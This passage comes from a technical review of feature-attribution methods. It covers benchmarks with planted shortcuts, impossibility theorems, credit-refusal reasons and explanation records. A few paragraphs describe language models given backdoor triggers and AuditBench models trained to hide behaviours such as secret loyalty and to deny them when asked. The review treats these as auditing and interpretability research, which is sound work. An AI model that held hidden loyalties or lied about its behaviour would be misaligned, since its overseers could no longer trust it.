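| LSTM | Gradient size | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LSTM | Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
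| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM on the two-token shortcuts. A precision of about 0.5 there means that the method typically found only one of the two tokens.

Small settings mattered as much as the choice of method. A token's embedding has many numbers, each with its own gradient, and "gradient size" is the length of the vector these gradients form. Averaging the gradients instead, so that positive and negative values cancel, cut BERT's precision on the single token from 0.99 to about 0.4. For Integrated Gradients on longer reviews, precision was 0.99 with mask tokens as the baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding tokens. The paper that introduced the method recommends zeros for text.

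Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. Their shortcuts are also extreme, because the tokens always determine the label.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, tried a milder version with GPT-2. They inserted one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones, changing only 0.3 percent of the training set. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84 to 54 percent when the reviews mentioned the "negative" actor. Accuracy still fell by 4 points when the names appeared in only 0.1 percent of reviews and matched the label only 80 percent of the time.

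A model that relies only partly on the name is a harder test. An explanation should attribute some of the output to the name, but not all of it, and researchers can compare the name's score with the measured effect of swapping it.

### Unit tests for attribution methods

Programmers use unit tests to check one small piece of code at a time. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to attribution in *XAI-Units*. Most of their tests pair synthetic data with a small network whose weights they set by hand to produce a single behaviour. They usually define the right answer by replacing features with zero and recording how the output changes. The table gives each method's mean squared error, so zero is perfect.

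| Behaviour | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | Sampled Shapley values | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.470 | 0.179 |
| One feature changes another's weight | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.128 | 0.099 |
| A zero has meaning | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
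| Logical AND | 0.094 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.355 | 0.064 |

All the methods pass the weighted-sum test. The second row covers cases where one feature cancels the effect of another. For example, a normal temperature suggests a low risk, but not if the patient has taken a drug against fever. Suppose one feature adds 2 to the output and another cancels it. The correct answer in the benchmark is +2 and −2. The gradient methods return 0 for both, because the cancellation switches off the part of the network that the gradient would pass through. Shapley values are +1 and −1, because the cancelling feature has an effect in only one of the two orders in which the features can be added.

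Some of the errors in the third row come from how the benchmark defines the right answer. Suppose a credit model multiplies salary by 1 for young applicants, coded 0, and by 3 for old applicants, coded 1. For an old applicant with a salary of 2, the output is 6. The benchmark's formula attributes 6 to salary and 0 to age, while the Shapley values are 4 and 2. Both attributions are complete, since each sums to 6, so the Shapley "error" is a different division of the same total.

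KernelSHAP estimates the same Shapley values, but its errors on cancelling features are much larger. Too few samples seems a more likely cause than the linear model, which Lee and colleagues blame, because that regression returns exact Shapley values when it has enough samples.

The test in the fourth row is meant to check that a highly informative feature with a value of 0, such as a heart rate of 0, gets a non-zero score. But the benchmark's own formula replaces the feature's value with 0, which changes nothing here, so it gives a heart rate of 0 no credit. A method can therefore pass the test without giving the feature a non-zero score.

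The benchmark was most useful for finding a software fault. One model has features that add the same amount to every class's logit, so they can't affect the class probabilities and should get no credit. DeepLIFT, which compares activations on the input with those on a baseline, had an error of 62.9 on this model. Lee and colleagues traced the error to Captum, which applied a normalisation step when explaining probabilities rather than when explaining logits. Correcting this reduced the error to zero.

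They also fine-tuned two versions of a language model with one billion parameters to reply with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained "Bumfuzzle". Both versions responded to the word every time, but the more aggressively trained one solved only 8 percent of a set of maths problems, compared with about 50 percent for the other.

Occlusion scored 1.00 for the aggressive version and 0.08 for the other on a measure of how much of the positive credit went to "Bumfuzzle". Integrated Gradients scored close to zero for both. Two models with the same visible response can therefore produce very different test results, and a benchmark that included only the aggressive version would have made occlusion look perfect.

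### Preferences for certain words and positions

A planted shortcut tests whether a method finds something that is there. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested what happens when there is nothing to find by training BERT and the newer ModernBERT on random labels. The inputs were sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas in random order. Neither the tokens nor their positions predicted the label, and the models did no better than chance.

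The researchers recorded which token each of six methods ranked first, over ten training runs. If a method has no position bias, its top token should fall equally often at each position. They measured each method's distance from that even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. For BERT, the plain gradient scored 0.39, 0.53 and 0.44 on the three datasets, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.15, 0.11 and 0.23. On one dataset, the plain gradient was strongly biased towards the first token. ModernBERT's explanations had less position bias on average than BERT's, but more bias towards particular tokens.

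Kamp and colleagues expect such bias to come from the explanation methods instead of the models, but the evidence doesn't establish this. A model with chance accuracy has learned nothing useful, yet it may still respond to the first token for no good reason, and a faithful attribution would show this. The methods' disagreement on the same model doesn't show where the bias comes from either, since they measure different things.

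Sufficiency and comprehensiveness didn't reveal the bias. Both were close to zero for every method, and a sufficiency of zero would normally count as excellent. But Kamp and colleagues measured changes in the probability of the correct label. When the labels are random, changes towards and away from the correct label cancel out on average, even if individual outputs change a lot. Measuring the size of each change, regardless of its direction, would be a better test.

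The researchers then trained the models to recognise text about causes, which the models did almost perfectly. Each test text had three sentences, and the researchers presented these in all six orders. BERT's attributions slightly favoured the last sentence. Someone using these methods on BERT should therefore reorder the sentences before concluding that the last one matters most.

### Transformers with known circuits

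To test explanations of a model's internals, researchers need to know what each component does. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a human-readable program into transformer weights. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 such programs with their compiled weights.

Unlike trained transformers, compiled ones have mostly zero weights and activations, and they never store several features in the same activations, which trained networks are thought to do. A method could do well on compiled transformers because their irrelevant parts are obviously inactive.

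*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead trains networks to follow a known program. It assigns each step of the program to a component of the network. It then trains the network to match the program's output when a component's activations are replaced with those from another input and the matching change is made in the program.

Checking only the components in the intended circuit allows other components to take part in the computation. For example, a network trained to compute 3x + 2 might do some of the arithmetic in a component that is supposed to be idle. Gupta and colleagues therefore also patch the idle components and penalise any change in the output. Their full collection has 86 models, and they trained the main 16 until both checks succeeded on every validation example.

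InterpBench compares methods for finding circuits on its main models. ACDC, which tests connections by patching them, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep. A fast gradient estimate of the patching effects did poorly, but averaging the gradients over several steps made it competitive with ACDC. This multi-step kind of method also did best on language models in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which is some evidence that results from the small models carry over to language models.

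But each model performs only one task and has too few internal features for a useful test of sparse autoencoders, so Gupta and colleagues left them out. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to a language model with a planted trigger linked to French output. It warns that a feature in a late layer can get a high attribution because it helps to produce the French text, even if changing it doesn't control the response to the trigger. A test of internal explanations should therefore check both how features are ranked and what changing them does.

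### Faults that nobody is looking for

In the tests above, the researchers know which token or component to look for, but someone inspecting a real model usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

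To confirm that a model used the signal, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes. They called a model faulty if it then assigned more than 85 percent of these images to the planted class, and normal if it assigned fewer than 10 percent. They then compared saliency maps using SSIM, the image similarity measure described earlier. The table gives their results for the tag on hand X-rays.

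| Maps compared | What a high value means | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged images, and a map of only the tag | The method finds a known tag | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and normal models on untagged images | The fault is hard to notice | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and a map of only the tag | The method raises a false alarm | 0.56 | 0.61 |

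The maps highlighted a visible tag both for the faulty model, which relied on it, and for a normal model, which did not. None of the methods reliably detected reliance on the blurred background.

The second row is harder to interpret. A faithful map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, so this result reflects a limit of explaining single inputs and doesn't show that the maps are wrong. The paper's guide classes 0.37 as weak similarity, so the maps did differ between the faulty and normal models. But maps from two normal models trained separately might differ as well, and an inspector couldn't tell from the difference that they should look for a tag.

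*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective even for unknown signals. It proposes a measure of effectiveness that can be used to compare all types of explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

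| Explanation shown | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warned about possible shortcuts | Normal model, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Without a warning, explanations made people less willing to recommend the faulty model, but people did not reject it. Only those who were warned and saw concept scores from TCAV rejected it. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on concepts that the user chooses, so someone has to think of the tag before TCAV can test for it.

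Newer methods are meant to suggest what to look for. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extract the sound segments that explain each of many predictions and have audio-language models describe them. A language model then finds recurring themes, and a person reviews the list. In one case, this method revealed that a classifier was using laughter to predict applause. Combining many explanations reveals patterns that a listener might dismiss in a single recording.

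A suspicious pattern in the data doesn't prove that the model uses it. *UNMASK* (2026) therefore separates the search for text attributes that correlate with the label from the causal test of whether the classifier relies on them.

For language models, *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. Tools for inspecting the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts and returned the replies. This suggests that someone searching for an unknown fault should start by trying varied inputs, then use explanations to investigate any unusual behaviour.

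### Whether the results carry over

The main objection to all these tests is that a method may find a planted fault and miss a natural one. Planted shortcuts are usually simple, and each model has only one. Results fail to carry over even between planted cases. Gradient times input had a precision of 1.00 for a single token in the LSTM but only 0.35 for a token in context in longer reviews. The *AuditBench* models were also easier to audit when trained on synthetic documents than when trained on demonstrations of the behaviour.

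Failure on an easy case is usually informative. If a method can't find a token that determines the label on its own, there is little reason to trust it with subtler evidence. But hand-built models can also be unusually hard to explain. On the cancelling features, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 for the hand-built network and 0.060 for trained ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many units, so the gradient is less likely to vanish.

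A failure should count against a method only if the benchmark's right answer matches what the method is meant to measure and the test model resembles the one people will use. The best way to meet the second condition is to train a copy of the deployed model further so that it relies on a known shortcut. If the weights are private, the provider would need to do this.

### Running the cases at each release

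After changing software, developers rerun regression tests to check that what used to work still does. The regression tests for an explanation interface can include models whose behaviour is known, with fixed weights, inputs and settings.

| Test model | Expected result | When to run it |
|---|---|---|
| 3a + 10b, and other models with exact answers | Scores match each method's own formula | After every code change |
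| A classifier with a planted shortcut | The planted tokens rank at the top | At each release |
| A classifier that saw the same tokens with random labels | The tokens rank no higher than other rare words | At each release |
| A transformer with a known circuit | The interface returns the right components | After changes to the code that reads activations |

The expected answers should differ between methods, as they did for 3a + 10b earlier, because a test that required the same scores from every method would reject correct code.

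Because the weights stay fixed, any change in the scores must come from the software or from random sampling. Suppose LIME finds the planted token in 98 percent of 500 reviews. The standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, so a fall to 97.5 percent in the next release might be chance, but a fall to 95 percent would need investigation. When developers add support for a new type of model, they should plant the shortcuts again in a model of that type, because the results for BERT and the LSTM differed so much.

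Developers may also tune the default settings until the known cases pass. To guard against this, a colleague can plant a few faults without telling the developers what to look for, and record whether they find the faults using only the interface.

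## Which questions attribution scores can answer

An attribution method can find every planted shortcut and still not give users the information they need. For example, one attribution is unlikely to be enough both for a loan applicant who wants to know whether paying off a credit card would help and for an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses the applicant's postcode.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations, which condense a model, with statistics such as p-values, which condense a dataset. P-values have a precise meaning, yet scientists often misread them. Bordt and colleagues argue that most attributions lack a precise meaning, because different methods are all said to measure "importance" but give different results. They think counterfactuals are clearer, because a counterfactual shows what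 would have to change to get a different prediction.

This criticism seems too broad, because some methods fully specify the comparison they make. An occlusion score, for example, measures how far the output falls when a blank replaces a given word. The table is organized by question, with a suggested statistic for each.

| Question | Suitable statistic | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| What would the output be if this feature had another value? | The model's output on the changed input | Other values |
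| Which way would a tiny change move the output? | The gradient | Larger changes |
| Does the model respond to this feature near this input? | Outputs for many nearby values of the feature | Effects that need other features to change too |
| How does each feature contribute to the difference from a reference case? | Integrated Gradients or Shapley values | The effect of a small change |
| What should someone change to get a better result? | Several counterfactuals | Whether the change is possible or wise |
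| What reason should an affected person receive? | A comparison with suitable reference cases | What would reverse the decision |

### Equal scores and opposite slopes

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divide the difference between a model's output on an input and its output on a baseline among the input's features. People often use these scores to predict the effect of a small change to the input. The table shows how this can go wrong for three models with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1.

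| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| g(x) = 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.88 |
| h(x) = 1 − x up to 0.5, then x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.10 |

When a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's attribution to equal the model's output at 1 minus its output at 0. Models f and g therefore both get an attribution of 1, even though a small increase in the feature raises the output of f and lowers that of g. Model h gets 0, even though it is identical to f wherever the feature is above 0.5.

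*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem affects every method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

The theorem concerns how the model behaves when one feature moves within a chosen interval around the input. It has two conditions:

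- **The feature and the baseline.** The feature can vary continuously over a range wider than the interval, and the baseline gives some weight to values in that range but outside the interval.
- **The models.** The class of possible models includes all those that behave in the specified way inside the interval and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

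Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a hypothesis test. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative is that it falls. The user applies some rule to the attribution to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping it, in the worst case over all the models for which it is true. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it, in the worst case over all the models for which the alternative is true. The theorem states that, for any rule,

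specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the attribution and rejects at random 30 percent of the time already reaches this limit, with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. The rule "a positive score means the output rises" is right about f but wrong about g, so its sensitivity is zero.

The proof generalises the three-model example. Bilodeau and colleagues take any behaviour inside the interval and any attribution score, and construct a model that has both by adjusting its output outside the interval. A model that rises inside the interval can therefore have the same score as one that falls there, so it is impossible to distinguish them with a rule based on the score alone.

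Such failures can be common. One example is the family of models ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, with an input of 1. If the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for 31 percent of the models. Bilodeau and colleagues put the rate at a quarter or more for models of this kind, but it depends on the baseline and is only about 2.5 percent with a single baseline of 0.75.

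### Tests on trained networks

Training might not produce models like the awkward ones in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test examples per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in each direction and recorded the output. They then checked whether they could use attributions to predict which direction gave the higher average output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

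SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. On some of the tabular datasets, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better, probably because they describe the model's behaviour near the input. On images, every method was close to guessing.

These results suggest that the theorem matters for ordinary networks as well as specially constructed ones. They provide less evidence about typical uses of saliency maps, because the image tests changed single pixels and people usually ask about whole regions.

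### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model on altered inputs. To find out whether a model responds to a feature, the user tries n random values within a distance δ and checks whether the output changes. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect a change of at least ε, they give the test a specificity of 1 and

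sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this formula gives a sensitivity of 92 percent for five runs. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90 percent takes roughly 20,000 runs. Testing the ten separately would take about 50 runs, but could miss effects that appear only when several features change at once.

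Users rarely know L for a neural network, so they usually can't calculate the exact sensitivity. The altered inputs can also be off-distribution. Even so, a direct query measures the behaviour in question, and a user who cares about one change needs only one extra run.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies when a user sees only the attribution and the model could be almost anything. A user who knows the model is linear can recover each feature's slope by dividing the feature's score by its distance from the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient can reliably show whether a model is sensitive to a sufficiently small change.

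The theorem also doesn't make complete attributions false, since moving from 0 to 1 did raise the output by 1 for both f and g. The good results for planted tokens don't contradict the theorem either, because those tests measured whether a method could find a token that determined the label, not whether it could predict the effect of a small change to a continuous feature.

Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. Their proof covers continuous features, and a criterion is either in force or not, so the proof doesn't apply directly. The inference is still unsafe, because a criterion's effects can average out to zero if it helps in some combinations of criteria and harms in others.

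*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reaches a broader negative result. It defines an explanation as informative if adding it to the prediction makes the set of possible models less complex. By this standard, even the gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the slope at one point barely restricts the function elsewhere. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general, but informative if the trees are known to be shallow.

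They conclude that explanations are meaningless unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. That goes too far, since a gradient still measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. But one of their remedies would suit an explanation interface. The provider could state a region around the input in which the explanation remains valid.

### Choosing what to change

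People who want a better decision need to know in which direction to change their input. Suppose a person can change the input by at most δ and needs an improvement of at least τ. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) calls an attribution recourse sensitive if it points towards a sufficient change whenever one exists within δ. The paper calls an attribution robust if it varies continuously with the input, so that almost identical people don't get very different advice.

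They prove that no attribution method can always have both properties. Except in trivial cases, for any measure of improvement that depends only on the outputs before and after the change, there is a continuous model for which no method can have both.

For example, suppose a model outputs x², and a person can change x by up to 2 and wants to raise the output by at least 1.

| Current x | Directions that work | Attribution needed |
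|---|---|---|
| Below −0.75 | Left | Negative |
| −0.75 to 0.75 | Left or right | Positive or negative, but not zero |
| Above 0.75 | Right | Positive |

A continuous attribution has to cross zero somewhere in the middle range. At that point it gives the person no direction, although either direction would work. SmoothGrad's score is 2x, so it fails at x = 0.

Fokkema and colleagues found similar failures with a program that accepts profile pictures only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. Darkening the background would have fixed one rejected picture, but all the methods returned flat maps. One version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive score, which suggests brightening the whole picture equally, but that would leave the contrast unchanged.

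Counterfactuals, by contrast, always provide recourse when it is available, but their advice can change abruptly between similar inputs. For example, if a model rejects everyone inside a circle, the advice for a person just left of the centre is to move left, while the advice for someone just right of it is to move right.

Fokkema and colleagues put recourse ahead of robustness when the two conflict, and discuss four ways round the problem:

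- **Accept occasional jumps.** The points where advice jumps may be rare, but many people can be close to one.
- **Use a simple model.** Both properties are possible if the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that everything on a straight line between two accepted inputs is also accepted. Linear classifiers qualify, but few complex models do.
- **Explain in terms of other features.** A model may be linear in more abstract features, although people then have to work out how to change those.
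- **Return several options.** For x², the interface would return both directions in the middle range.

The last seems best for a general interface, since it requires no change to the model and lets people choose the option easiest for them.

A change that improves the model's output may still be bad advice. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) shows that recommendations can stop working if many people follow them and the developer then refits the model. Suppose a model favours loan applicants with a landline, and every rejected applicant gets one. Landlines then no longer distinguish reliable borrowers, and the refitted model may reject the same people again. The paper therefore advises recommending changes only to features that cause the real outcome. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2024)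 concludes more broadly that recourse isn't reliably beneficial.

### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders have a narrower task. When they refuse credit, federal law requires them to give the applicant the principal reasons, or notice of the right to request them, in an adverse action notice. The regulator is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets out what counts as a reason:

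- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the notice can't omit a principal one.
- The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.
- Lenders may choose their method. One acceptable method selects the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the passing score. Another uses the average for all applicants.

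The CFPB stated in 2022 that the duty applies fully to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues explain that the underlying requirements still apply, even after a 2026 change to the regulation.

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing these notices. The procedure groups related features into factors and uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among them. The factors with the largest shares are given as the reasons. The table shows which choices the rules and the notice's purpose help to settle.

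| Choice | What the setting supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible factors | Only those the model scored | How to group and encode them |
| Content of the notice | A short list of factors, without amounts | The exact number |
| Reference | Approved applicants close to the passing score | Which of those applicants |
| Interactions | No single rule | How a joint effect should count |

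The accuracy requirement is a reason to avoid conditional replacement, which earlier gave half the credit to a feature the model ignored. But the requirement doesn't determine how to define the factors. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that grouping ages into ranges can make age look more or less important, so a lender could hide an awkward reason through such choices.

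**Reference.** Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference near the passing score because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. It should also show the applicant where the application fell short. The rules allow other comparisons, and Nair and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a profile at a favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

For the same applicant and model, the main reason for a lower score can change with the comparison group, even among people who barely passed. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulate an applicant who has a recent serious delinquency and is using 53 percent of the available revolving credit. When the applicant is compared with a broad group of people who barely passed, the delinquency contributes most to the gap in scores. When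 the comparison is with passing applicants who have more similar delinquency histories and use 27 percent of their revolving credit on average, the applicant's higher credit use contributes most.

Sudjianto and Burakov also distinguish the reasons for a score from evidence about the applicant's real risk. Suppose applicants with otherwise similar records have a 10 percent chance of default, and learning about this applicant's revolving credit raises the estimate to 20 percent. The odds of default rise by a factor of 2.25, which measures the strength of the evidence. This factor doesn't show why the applicant scored below someone who passed, so it isn't a reason to list in the notice.

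**Interactions.** In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency on its own raises the log-odds by 3, and recent credit inquiries on their own raise them by 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
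| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons based on Shapley values would list delinquency and inquiries. But correcting the credit-use figure alone would improve the score more than correcting either of those. If that figure were wrong in the applicant's file, nothing in the notice would suggest checking it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone has the opposite weakness. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so both score zero, as with the two copies of "superb" earlier.

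Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the rules don't determine which of these rankings to use. Shapley values suit a notice meant to divide responsibility for the gap in scores, while single corrections often better help applicants find errors. A lender could compute both and have someone review the applications where the reasons differ.

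## What each record should state

A lender that ranks an applicant's factors in two ways has to record which ranking produced the reasons in the notice, or nobody can check those reasons later. It also has to record the baseline, the replacement for absent features and most of the other choices described so far, because a reader can't work them out from the scores.

### A ten-item checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose ten things that a study should report about its attributions, grouped into the question, the method and the evidence. Their list is meant for authors and reviewers and is not an agreed standard. The table turns the items into fields of a record.

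| Group | Item | Fields | When to fill them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1. Model and target | Model version, input, target score, logit or probability | Every call |
| Question | 2. Features | Unit, grouping, any changes for display | Every call |
| Question | 3. Baseline | Reference input or sample | Every call |
| Method | 4. Absence | Replacement for absent features | Every call |
| Method | 5. Path or sampling | Steps, subsets or orders | Every call |
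| Method | 6. Guarantees | Completeness and other properties | Once |
| Method | 7. Approximation | Sample budget, seed, standard error, completeness gap | Every call |
| Evidence | 8. Dependence on the model | Result of a randomisation test | Once |
| Evidence | 9. Faithfulness and stability | At least one measure of each | Both |
| Evidence | 10. Known weaknesses | Those likely for this method and data | Both |

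"Once" means once for each combination of model version and method. Some items matter more for certain methods. For example, a KernelSHAP record needs the replacement and the sampling scheme, and a Grad-CAM record needs the layer.

The two examples that accompany the checklist show how easy it is to leave something out. The first applies TreeSHAP to a credit model with 14 columns. It reports no sampling error because the calculation is exact, but the scores depend on 1,000 reference rows from the training data, and another 1,000 could give different scores. It also reports an infidelity of 0.012. Because infidelity is a squared error and the target score is a probability, this implies a typical error of about 11 percentage points, which may be large. The example gives no measure of stability, although item 9 calls for one.

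The second example, Integrated Gradients on an image classifier, is more thorough. It reports a difference below 1 percent between 200 steps and 2,000. But it gives an insertion score of 0.74 without a random control, so a reader can't tell whether 0.74 is good.

Sarpong and Commey wrote the checklist for attributions. A record that includes a probe reading also needs the layer, the token position, the probe's version and its selectivity. Any record would be more useful if it also stated the claim the explanation is meant to support, the software version, and the input's distance from the training data.

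### What the fields cost

Developers can put the results they measure once in a separate file, here called a method card, and each record can link to it. The table shows the computation needed for the six-word film review using exact Shapley values, which take 64 model calls. It assumes the developers also divide each test review into six features.

| Field | When | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Versions, target, features, seed, sample budget | Every call | 0 |
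| Attribution and both target scores | Every call | 64 |
| Completeness gap | Every call | 0 more |
| Distance from the training data | Every call | 0 more, if the software saves the activations |
| Effect of deleting each word | Every call | 0 more, since the 64 versions include these |
| Scores with a second baseline | Important records | 64 |
| Scores for ten reworded inputs | Important records | 640 |
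| Deletion test on 500 ordinary reviews | Once | 32,000 |
| Randomised weights, on 200 of those reviews | Once | 12,800 |
| Planted token and random-label control, 500 reviews each | Once | 64,000, plus training two models |

The one-off tests take 108,800 calls, or about one extra call per explanation if the service returns 100,000 explanations before the next model version. Testing stability on individual inputs adds far more calls. Combined with the second baseline, it raises the number of calls per record from 64 to 768, so it makes sense to do this only for important records and a random sample of the rest.

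### A complete record

This record completes the one for the invented film review. All the values are made up.

| Field | Value (invented) |
|---|---|
| Status | Explanation returned |
| Claim | Which words raised or lowered the score most, compared with blank text |
| Model and software | review-classifier 3.2, explainer 1.4 |
| Input | "A dull plot but superb acting" |
| Target score | Logit of "positive": 1.8 at the input, 0.2 at the baseline |
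| Features | Six words, signed scores |
| Baseline and replacement | Mask tokens, which the model also saw in training |
| Method | Exact Shapley values, all 64 versions, no seed needed |
| Attribution | A 0.0, dull −1.1, plot −0.1, but +0.4, superb +2.1, acting +0.3 |
| Completeness gap | 0.0 |
| Distance from the training data | 2.1, with a cut-off of 4; 2 of the 64 versions exceed the cut-off |
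| Fall in logit after deleting one word | "superb" 1.9, "dull" −1.0, others from −0.1 to 0.3 |
| Second baseline, a neutral review (logit 0.4) | superb +2.2, dull −0.9, but −0.1, others unchanged |
| Largest change in any score over ten rewordings | 0.3 |
| Method card: randomised weights | Rank correlation with the original scores: 0.04 |
| Method card: planted token | Ranked first in 98% of reviews, and in 17% when its labels were random |
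| Method card: deletion on 500 reviews | Logit falls by 1.2 for the top word, 0.2 for a random word |
| Known weaknesses | One score per word hides interactions |

The record supports the claim that "superb" raised the logit most and "dull" lowered it most, since both baselines and the deletions give the same result. The role of "but" is unclear because it scores +0.4 with one baseline and −0.1 with the other. The interface could mark that score as uncertain and still return the other scores.

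The deletion result for this review is weak evidence on its own, because a random guess would pick "superb" one time in six. The result for 500 reviews is stronger evidence, but it is an average, so the method could still fail on some kinds of review.

Few readers will want all these fields. A user could see one sentence about "superb" and "dull", with a link that reviewers can follow to the full record.

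### A record to reject

The next record is also invented. It looks tidy, and a heatmap of its scores would highlight a sensible word.

| Field | Value (invented) |
|---|---|
| Status | Explanation returned |
| Model | review-classifier 3.2 |
| Input | "The acting is not good" |
| Target score | "positive": 0.20 at the input, 0.50 at the baseline |
| Baseline | Default |
| Method | Shapley values, 4 random orders |
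| Attribution | The 0.00, acting 0.10, is 0.00, not 0.30, good 0.10 |
| Faithfulness | 0.91 (best of 12 settings) |
| Method card | review-classifier 3.1 |

A reviewer can find the faults without running the model. The first check is to add up the scores. They sum to 0.50 but should sum to −0.30, because the target score is 0.30 lower at the input than at the baseline. Sampling error can't explain the mismatch, because Shapley values estimated from even one ordering satisfy completeness.

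No score is negative, so the software probably stored absolute values. The reviewer can work out that "not" must be −0.30, but the scores add up to the correct total whether "good" is +0.10 and "acting" is −0.10 or the other way round. The reviewer therefore can't tell whether "good" counted for or against the review.

The reviewer then looks for missing settings. The target could be a logit or a probability, and "default" doesn't identify the baseline. The seed and standard error are missing. Sampling was also a poor choice, since the exact calculation takes only 32 calls, compared with up to 18 for four sampled orders.

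The faithfulness score of 0.91 has no named measure or random control, and it was picked from 12 results. The method card is for version 3.1 of the model. Its tests may not hold for version 3.2, so the developers need to repeat them.

Software could catch several of these faults by checking that every field has a value, that the scores add up and that the versions match. It would still accept a consistent record with false numbers. To catch those, a reviewer needs access to the model and should recompute a random sample of records from their stored settings.

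### When to return no explanation

An interface that always returns scores will sometimes return misleading ones. An interface should therefore be able to return "no reliable explanation", together with the prediction, the test that failed and its result. For the shopping list given to the film-review classifier, the reason would be that the list's distance from the training data is 9, above the cut-off of 4.

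| Condition | What might fix it |
|---|---|
| The input lies beyond the distance cut-off | Tests on inputs of that kind |
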